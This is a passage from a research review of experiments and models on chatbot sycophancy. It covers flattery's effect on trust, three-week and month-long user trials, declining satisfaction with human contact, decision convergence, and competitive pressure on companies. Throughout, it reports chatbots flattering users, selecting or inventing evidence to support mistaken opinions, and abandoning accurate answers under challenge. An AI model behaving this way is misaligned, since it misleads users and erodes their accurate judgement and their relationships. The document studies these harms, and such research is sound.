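The subject of the conversation may matter, because people have more reason to welcome correction about a date than about a quarrel, and a date is easier to check. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. The most sycophantic version was told to agree with people even at the expense of accuracy. On a separate test of factual questions, only 8.7% of its answers were accurate under repeated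 challenges, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Participants did not rate it as significantly less trustworthy than the ordinary version. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference, but probably not one as large as Carro found.

How users come to suspect the chatbot also matters. Carro's participants saw it endorse their own guesses, including some they knew were shaky. People who read a banner were only told that the chatbot "may" agree with them. The café owner, like Carro's participants, had seen for herself that the chatbot's praise was unreliable.

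*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that the subtlety of flattery matters even to someone who reasons perfectly. In the model, a user wants to know whether something is true, for example that a vaccine is safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, each with a 0.6 probability of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A flattering chatbot may invent evidence for the opinion she has just stated. If its developer has stopped it from inventing things, it can still choose a true piece of evidence that supports her opinion.

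Suppose she states the wrong opinion. An impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. The inventive flatterer does so every time. The flatterer that only selects needs just one of the two pieces to favour her, which happens with probability

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

Users soon notice when a chatbot supports them every time, but one that supports their mistaken opinions 64% of the time is much harder to distinguish from an impartial one, particularly if it flatters them in only some of its answers.

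Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several rates of flattery, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened much less often to a user who knew the chatbot might be flattering her, and who estimated how often it did, than to one who assumed it was impartial. But it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot could invent evidence, the informed user's risk was greatest at moderate rates of flattery and fell at high ones, because she then recognised the flattery. When it could only select true facts, her risk kept rising with the rate. The added risk for the informed user was small, but real users will probably do worse than the simulated one.

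Users can spot crude flattery within minutes, but it is doubtful that they eventually notice when a chatbot mirrors their views in a neutral tone with well-chosen facts. Training chatbots on raters' approval could make such mirroring more common, because raters may penalise only obvious flattery. A smaller share of users could then notice, even if the answers remain just as biased.

Whether noticing flattery lowers trust more than the flattery raised it also depends on the kind of flattery. In Carro's experiment, people relied less on the blatantly flattering chatbot than on ordinary ChatGPT within half an hour, so flattery had hardly raised trust to begin with. For advice about personal conflicts, a warning lowered moral trust by up to 0.18 standard deviations. That is less than flattery's gain over a chatbot that always criticises, but it could be more than the gain over a candid one. A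 warning is also a weak substitute for discovering the flattery oneself, which might lower trust far more after months of relying on the chatbot.

A fall in trust of either size would not necessarily undo the flattery's earlier effects. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants thought the chatbot was less honest but were no more willing to apologise. The café owner could likewise stop believing her chatbot's praise and still sign the lease, if she had come to see its arguments for the plan as her own.

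## Three weeks of flattery: what repeated use did

Most of the experiments described so far ended within an hour, so they can't show what happens to someone who comes back for advice week after week. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes the first experiment to follow people through repeated conversations with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. Over three weeks, participants showed no sign of growing disillusioned with the chatbot, but they became less satisfied with other people.

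### What people want from a friend

Three shorter studies in the same paper help explain this. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much different kinds of support would matter if they discussed it with someone close to them, or with a chatbot. They wanted understanding and care (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) far more from a person than from a chatbot, but wanted practical advice about equally from both.

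In the second study, 391 people had one conversation about a problem of their own with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on the things people mainly want from friends, by 0.54 standard deviations for understanding and care and 0.73 for recognition of strengths. It also left people more certain about what to do, by 0.39 standard deviations. But they rated its practical advice and new perspectives no more highly than the neutral chatbot's.

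In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally consult, discussed the problem with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The researchers didn't check whether the conversations took place or how they went.

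### Twelve conversations

For the three-week study, the researchers recruited a sample of American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot at all. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, and could choose from 16 topics each time. In every topic, the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because undeserved approval of such behaviour could do real harm.

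All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o and the same instructions about tone and format. The sycophantic one also had a hidden instruction to support the user's views. The neutral one needed a second step, because GPT-4o tends to agree with people anyway. The model first wrote a reply with no instruction about which side to take, and the second step removed any remaining validation. The challenging chatbot had the neutral one's instructions plus an invented earlier exchange in which the user had asked it to point out flaws in their reasoning.

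This test is fairer than Cheng and colleagues' because it used a neutral chatbot rather than a critical one, although a candid chatbot would also have approved of users who deserved it.

Of the people with a chatbot, 84.3% completed all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three versions. In the group without a chatbot, 90% completed the surveys at both the start and end.

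### Closer to a friend

After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and were in a better mood than people who used either of the others. They also found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, but this feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one. The other measures stayed flat or fell slightly.

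The faster rise is a little less certain than it looks. The researchers had planned a statistical model that let each person's rate of change vary, but the one they used let only starting levels vary. Such models tend to underestimate the uncertainty in a difference between two rates of change.

The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one on the broader outcomes:

| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
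|---|---|---|
| Gap between turning to the chatbot and to close friends and family for advice | 0.19 smaller | Yes |
| Gap between feeling understood by the chatbot and by other people | 0.25 smaller | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
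| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

The difference in the first row is 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It appeared early and lasted. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic chatbot as to someone close to them.

To find out why, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups would disappear if the groups were equal on some third measure. If people with the two chatbots had felt equally understood, about 59% of the difference in where they turned for advice would have disappeared. The figure was 48% for how helpful they found the conversations and 34% for how good they felt afterwards. These add up to more than 100% because the measures overlap. People who feel understood, for example, also tend to find a conversation helpful. Feeling surer of their opinions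 did not explain the difference, so the sycophantic chatbot seems to have gained on friends and family because it was pleasant and understanding.

Average satisfaction with social contact was 5.51 out of 7 among people who used the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but with the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13 points. In the mediation analysis, this smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, whereas how understood people felt by the chatbot did not explain it by itself. People seem to have found their friends less satisfying once a chatbot could nearly match them, even though their friends were no less understanding than before.

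This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers randomly assigned which chatbot people used, but not how people felt. Someone who had a bad month with friends might feel less understood by them and less satisfied with their company, whatever the chatbot did. The researchers tested one other explanation, that flattery makes people think worse of whoever they have quarrelled with. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did, though twelve conversations might.

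The satisfaction result also comes from an outcome the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance, and it compares two groups who both had a chatbot. The people without one answered only the first and last surveys, so they can't serve as a baseline for the weekly measures. Flattery may have lowered satisfaction, or three weeks with an impartial chatbot may have raised it.

### No sign of disillusionment

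The researchers did not track trust in the chatbot over the three weeks. They asked about trust in AI advice beforehand, to see whether it changed the size of the main effects, and it didn't. The closest substitutes are the ratings of helpfulness, which resemble performance trust, and the intention to act on the advice, which resembles reliance. The study measured nothing close to moral trust. If people had gradually seen through the flattery, helpfulness ratings and intention to act should both have dropped towards the neutral chatbot's level or below it, but they stayed higher.

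When the researchers asked at the end, participants could tell that the sycophantic chatbot had validated them more than it had challenged them, but they may not have realised that it would have validated almost anything.

These results are evidence against a quick loss of trust, but they are much less informative about a slow one. Participants earned a bonus for completing all the sessions, which gave them a reason to continue even if they had tired of the chatbot, so the similar dropout rates are only weak evidence that flattery drove nobody away. Participants also couldn't switch to another chatbot within the study, though in a separate study in the paper, most people who tried all three versions preferred the sycophantic one. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so users could not catch it contradicting advice it still had access to.

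Most importantly, nothing happened during the three weeks to expose the flattery. A study of the café owner's first three weeks, before a friend arrived with a second business plan, would also have found her content. Three weeks is also a short time for bad advice to have consequences.

### Does liking fade?

Other trials have lasted for weeks without testing sycophancy itself. In the most useful, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing feelings and claiming experiences of its own. They did this by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, or subtracting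 it to make the chatbot colder. Encouraging a relationship is another way of pleasing people, but it differs from sycophancy because a chatbot that claims to have feelings can still disagree with the user.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the cold versions would have caught up after about 11 more sessions, or a little over two weeks, but the trends might have levelled off instead. A company that tested the warm chatbot for a day would have overestimated how much people would like it a month later.

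People rated the warm and cold versions of the chatbot as equally helpful, and this did not change significantly over the month. They tired of the chatbot's manner but did not find it less useful, which looks more like boredom than a loss of performance trust.

Participants' attachment to the chatbot lasted better than their liking for it. The sadness they reported when a week's conversations ended grew by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. But the warm versions also left people about 6 points keener on future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that using the warm versions for a month did not benefit emotional or social health.

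The study classified 23% of participants as wanting their chatbot more over the month while liking it less, but 25% would fall into this group by chance if wanting and liking were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as to fall. The comparison between chatbots is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

So liking can fade while attachment persists, at least with this kind of warmth. Liking for sycophancy may not fade in the same way, since people's ratings of the sycophantic chatbot fell only slightly over three weeks. People may tire of a chatbot's jokes and stories faster than of its agreement, which applies to a new problem each time.

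The two studies also found opposite trends in how understood users felt. This feeling rose over three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial it fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Their measure also covered feeling connected to the chatbot and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts, and they asked about it weekly instead of after every conversation. The models and many of the topics also differed. Any of these differences could explain the opposite trends, so we can't assume that either is typical.

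The three-week study left out memory, but there is little evidence that memory changes users' opinions of a chatbot over time. Kirk and colleagues gave half the chatbots access to earlier conversations. People noticed easily, but it made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either summaries of their earlier sessions, their answers to a long questionnaire about themselves, or no personal information. How competent, useful and close it seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice. Five days is too short for a detailed profile to build up, and neither trial tested whether memory makes flattery more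 convincing.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or voice and on various topics. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They chose how long to talk, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Those who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, so high trust didn't mean that things were going well. Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so they couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen.

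Measuring how much people use a chatbot wouldn't have filled this gap. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a two-week trial of an emotional support chatbot. People started conversations about as often throughout, but their messages got about 4.3% shorter each day, which compounds to a fall of about 44% over 13 days. A company tracking message length would have thought its users were losing interest, yet their average rating of the chatbot's helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

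Some of the harm AI use does to human relationships may not depend on flattery. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those blocked for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Their satisfaction with social contact rose by 0.14, which was not quite statistically significant. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI.

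This is compatible with the finding that sycophancy did not reduce the time people spent with others. Both groups in that comparison had a chatbot, so if chatbots take time away from friends, both groups would have lost it. Even a candid chatbot may reduce the time people spend with others, and a flattering one may also leave them less satisfied.

### A trial that could test the argument

None of these studies combined months of use, a real chance to leave and a way to discover the flattery. A trial with all three would compare two versions of a general-purpose chatbot for at least six months. One would agree with and praise users about as much as a popular product does. The other would agree when the user had a good case and tell the user when they didn't. Both would need to write equally well, and be equally accurate when the user gave no hint of an opinion. Two further groups, one with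 praise alone and one with stance adaptation alone, would show which did more damage.

Researchers would pay participants only for answering surveys, not for using the chatbot, and would keep surveying those who switched to a rival. They would also need usage logs, because self-reports may not match actual use. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues ended their ban on AI use, people who had given up AI for the full fortnight reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the others did, but the logs that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

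The chatbot would have to make mistakes that participants could discover. Participants might ask it to predict something they would soon learn for themselves, such as how many people would come to an event they were organising. They would write down their own estimate first, so that researchers could calculate the weight of advice and see whether reliance changed after a bad prediction. Some participants could do this weekly and others every two months. If flattery damaged trust more in the weekly group, the result would support Gentzkow and Shapiro's view that a source gains less from agreeing with people when they learn the truth afterwards.

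Each month, a short survey would measure performance trust, moral trust, and trust in the company. It shouldn't mention flattery, because doing so might prompt people to look for it. At six months, researchers could ask a random subset of users whether the chatbot would have given the same answer to someone with the opposite opinion. This would give a rough estimate of p, the share of users who had noticed the flattery.

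Half of each group would see a demonstration only after that. It could build on *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the chat histories of 52 people and found that many had not realised how they relied on AI for personal judgements, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. In a trial of flattery, participants could see some of their own old questions with the chatbot's answers to a user who held the opposite view. People with the candid chatbot would need to see the same demonstration, since looking closely at any chatbot might lower trust in it. The researchers would measure trust immediately and again a month later, because Chan and Sengupta's shoppers drifted back towards the flattering store within three days.

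Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d² people

Suppose that after six months the early gain from flattery has disappeared, and the one user in five who noticed the flattery has lost half a standard deviation of trust. Average trust would then be only 0.1 standard deviations lower than with the candid version. Detecting that difference would take about 1,570 people per group, all still answering surveys at six months. The three-week study had about 340 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

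If users already trusted the flattering version less before the demonstration, the argument would hold for ordinary use. If they trusted it more until the demonstration and that trust then collapsed, flattery would have made trust fragile without eroding it, and what happened to users would depend on whether anything exposed the flattery.

Giving people flattering advice for months while they make real decisions is ethically difficult, but an AI company could largely avoid the problem. When it next makes its chatbot less sycophantic, it could leave a small random group of users on the old version for a while, much as Facebook did when it tested its feed without some of the quality measures. Nobody would get more flattery than before, and the company could stop the test early if those users began to come to harm.

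## Whether users and competition demand more flattery

If users prefer the more flattering of two chatbots, competition should push companies towards flattery, regardless of the later effects on users. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether users have this preference.

### What people choose

In the last study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, for three turns each. The chatbots were labelled only A, B and C and presented in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. The reported test statistic implies that between a fifth and a quarter chose each of the other two.

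People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than everyone else to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say it was easiest to talk to. They mentioned useful advice about as often as everyone else. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was objective.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary level of sycophancy with a higher one. Their 1,510 American participants used a baseline chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and another whose hidden instructions had one extra sentence, telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later decision.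 This choice took effect for one participant in a hundred, so they had some reason to answer honestly.

| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The drop in demand is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and all three effects of sycophancy are tiny. But the margin of error for demand runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points, so any gain would probably be very small. A company would have done far better by improving the model than by making it more flattering.

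### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly studied how sycophantic advice affects decisions. Each participant faced 10 of 30 tasks, most of them from economics, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after about three minutes with a chatbot. If the chatbot pushed people further the way they already leaned, the gap between those who leaned opposite ways would grow.

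The baseline chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two groups' decisions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people who decided without a chatbot. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have made the experts more pessimistic by mentioning sycophancy before asking for predictions.

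The extra sentence raised the supporting share of the chatbot's arguments from 62% to 77%. With this version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore widens the gap, but at its ordinary level, the useful information in the conversation more than offset this effect.

The 0.22 figure probably overstates the convergence. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so someone who leaned towards one could only keep that choice or switch to the other, and even random changes of mind would narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those decisions with a measure of confidence, the convergence fell to between 0.13 and 0.14.

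Convergence isn't always an improvement. A person who hates risk and a person who enjoys it have good reasons to invest differently, so a chatbot that makes their investments more alike may serve one of them badly.

Participants also rated how sure they were that the best decision lay on one side of a set threshold. The more sycophantic chatbot drove the two groups' ratings apart by 0.12 standard deviations. The groups became surer of opposite conclusions without acting very differently, at least within the few minutes of the experiment.

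### Discounting the flattery one expects

Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model in which users correct for the flattery they expect, to explain how slanted advice can bring people's views closer together. Suppose two people are planning cafés on the same street. One expects 200 customers a day and the other 100. A chatbot has evidence pointing to 140, but shifts its answer towards each user's view by β. Each user subtracts the slant she expects, β̄, and averages the result with her own estimate.

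| Actual slant | Slant the users expect | What the chatbot tells them | Final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 140 and 140 | 170 and 120 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 160 and 120 | 170 and 120 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 160 and 120 | 180 and 110 | 70 |
| 50 | 20 | 190 and 90 | 185 and 105 | 80 |
| 70 | 20 | 210 and 70 | 195 and 95 | 100 |

A slant that users fully expect does no harm, since they reach the same estimates as they would with an honest chatbot. Only the excess misleads them. In general, if users give the corrected advice a weight w and start with a gap of Δμ between their estimates, the gap changes by

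w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

In the last row, the excess is 50 and the starting gap is 100, so the two terms cancel and the advice doesn't change the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot had roughly this effect.

In this model, unpredictable flattery makes a chatbot less useful even when users discount it correctly on average. A user who can't tell whether the slant is 5 or 35 has to treat the chatbot as a noisier source and give it less weight. She learns less from it, but she isn't deceived and won't be disappointed later because, like Prendergast's manager, she never trusted the advice too much.

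The best evidence that users discount flattery is that the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned how much flattery to expect. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should also have narrowed the gap more among regular users than among the rest, and by a similar amount. But the two groups' results with that chatbot were almost identical, though imprecise.

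A simpler explanation for both results is that regular users may have given the advice more weight because they found the conversations considerably more useful. Because w multiplies everything in the formula's brackets, a higher w increases convergence when the slant is modest, but makes little difference when the excess slant nearly cancels the starting gap. The experiment shows that ordinary sycophantic advice can still inform people. It is weaker evidence that they see through the sycophancy, and the café owner, who took a month of praise at face value, did not.

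### A preferred level of validation

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that chatbots may already be close to the amount of validation users like best, which would reconcile the two experiments. Suppose validation runs from 0 to 10 and a user's favourite level is 6. She would choose a chatbot at 8 over ones at 2 and 0 because 8 is nearest to 6, but she would choose one at 6 over one at 8.

None of the three chatbots that the 500 people tried was an ordinary one. As in the three-week study, the researchers had removed validation from the neutral chatbot's replies and instructed the sycophantic one to support the user. An unmodified chatbot would probably have given more validation than the neutral one and less than the sycophantic one. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic chatbot therefore preferred a lot of validation to hardly any, but they might have preferred a moderate amount to either.

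Naveed and Fain tested a wider range of chatbots, including an ordinary one, two sycophantic versions and an "objective" version instructed to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. On a test where 50% would be neutral, the objective version agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time, the ordinary one 71.7% and the most sycophantic one 89.5%.

Participants discussed policies with one of four chatbot versions. On average, the objective version scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot on trust, satisfaction or respect. Approval therefore rose between the objective and ordinary versions and then levelled off, though the study was small enough to miss a modest change after that. Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger study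 found a slight decline from the ordinary to the sycophantic versions.

The idea works only if people's preferences differ somewhat. If everyone preferred about the same level, hardly anyone would have chosen the challenging chatbot over the neutral one, yet at least a fifth of participants did.

### Other ways to reconcile the results

People may also want different things from different conversations, such as to feel understood when describing a quarrel with a sister, or to get the right number when estimating a tax bill. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants were keener to consult a chatbot about tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less keen to consult it about moral ones. Chatbots' sycophancy seems to vary in a similar way. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* tested ten models and generally found more sycophancy in answers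 about personal conflicts than in answers about conflicts at work.

Neither result shows that people want more than the ordinary level of flattery when the subject is personal. Conlon and Schwardmann don't report demand for the more sycophantic chatbot separately for moral tasks, and deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger is not much like a family quarrel. Hall and Hart's experiment is more relevant because it dealt with relationship problems. Their validating chatbot had much the same effects as a popular model with its default settings, which suggests that extra validation adds little even in personal conversations. But this is only one experiment, and it didn't ask people to choose between the two chatbots.

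People may instead have disliked the neutral chatbot's manner. All three chatbots in the choice experiment had the same instructions about tone, but deleting affirmations from a finished reply could easily leave it stilted or cold. Someone might say a chatbot "understood me best" or was "easiest to talk to" either because the alternative felt cold or because they enjoyed agreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge the same problem with their objective version, because their instructions changed both tone and agreement.

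The experiments compared different ranges of flattery, so their results don't contradict each other, and Naveed and Fain's ratings are consistent with users preferring a level near the ordinary one. But the experiments can't show whether users prefer more flattery for personal advice than for economic decisions, because nobody has offered the same set of chatbots for both. They also can't distinguish a preference for agreement from a preference for warmth.

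In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, warm criticism seemed about as honest as warm flattery, although the estimate was imprecise. A company might be able to give candid advice without losing users if they mainly want warmth, but if they want agreement itself, candour will lose it some approval however kindly the chatbot puts things.

### Tuning flattery to the user

The best level of flattery may depend on the user. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for advice about health and relationships, some participants called the chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me", while others valued the validation, often because they had no comparable support from people. A chatbot set to the average of these preferences might suit neither group.

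In the three-week study, flattery's main effects on users' attitudes and relationships were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This gives some reason to doubt that companies could identify the people whom flattery affects most. People can still differ in how much they enjoy flattery, even if it affects them equally.

Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are testing whether the right level of sycophancy differs between users. LaMontagne's undated article *AI Sycophancy*, for the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes three stages. The researchers first measure how sycophantic leading models are, then test how far different levels of sycophancy move people's opinions, and finally examine whether people make better or worse decisions. They distinguish numerical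 from verbal sycophancy, which roughly correspond to stance adaptation and praise respectively.

The decision experiments vary both kinds of sycophancy at random. Participants also report how confident they are at the start and how much of the sycophancy they recognise. Zuo gives the examples of a new employee who lacks confidence and might benefit from more encouragement, and an experienced manager who might trust a blunter chatbot more.

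The project is unfinished, and LaMontagne reports no results. Cheng and Reshidi cite a 2026 benchmark by Raux and colleagues that measures leading models' sycophancy in substance and tone, which is probably the project's first stage. The later stages should be more informative, because they will measure the quality of people's decisions as well as their reactions. A company that personalised its chatbot using ratings alone would learn how much flattery each user likes, and might give the most to someone who already relies on the chatbot too heavily.

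Even encouragement for the new employee carries a risk, because training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. A company that tried to increase only verbal flattery might also get some numerical flattery.

### Where competition leads

Cheng and colleagues worry that users' preference for validation "may unduly incentivize sycophancy". To see whether the market was moving that way, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But 73.5% were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic version. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated change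 of −0.24 percentage points a year).

This is good evidence against a race towards more flattery, at least in the first reply to a question about an economic decision. It is weaker evidence about long personal conversations, or about products that remember their users. Memory tends to increase agreement, so a product could become more sycophantic over time even if its underlying model did not.

Competition hasn't led companies to the same level of sycophancy either. In the tests of ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while the most sycophantic included Doubao Seed 1.8, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Users with strong preferences therefore have some choice, if they know about the differences.

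Companies might also learn little from users who object to flattery. Noshin and colleagues describe people who reacted to ChatGPT's flattery by using the chatbot only for practical tasks. These people no longer trust it with personal matters, but they still count as active users, so a company that tracks return visits could miss their loss of trust.

Competition could also increase sycophancy even without user demand for it. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company shades answers towards the user's view to avoid checks that would expose its chatbot as less reliable than advertised. This incentive grows if advertised reliability rises while reliability on the user's topic stays the same. Companies competing on mathematics scores could therefore make their chatbots more agreeable about tax law. The flat trend since 2024 shows no such increase, but it doesn't rule out the effect, because chatbots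 have also become more reliable on everyday topics. In the model, sycophancy fades as actual reliability catches up with advertised reliability.

The level of flattery users like isn't necessarily good for them. Naveed and Fain's objective version was right 81.9% of the time after users repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary chatbot. People nevertheless trusted the objective version less when they discussed policies with it, although the accuracy and trust results come from separate tests. Candour also didn't always help. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly.

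Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary sycophantic advice can be better than no advice, but they did not compare it with advice from a candid chatbot. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with a less biased alternative, random examples, and found that the chatbot helped people far less.

Users therefore seem to reward flattery up to about the level that popular chatbots already supply, but mostly not beyond it, so a company that adds more can expect to gain little or nothing. A company that removes flattery may lose approval even if its answers improve, particularly if the chatbot also becomes colder. As a result, competition may keep flattery near the level users like rather than lower it to the level that serves them.
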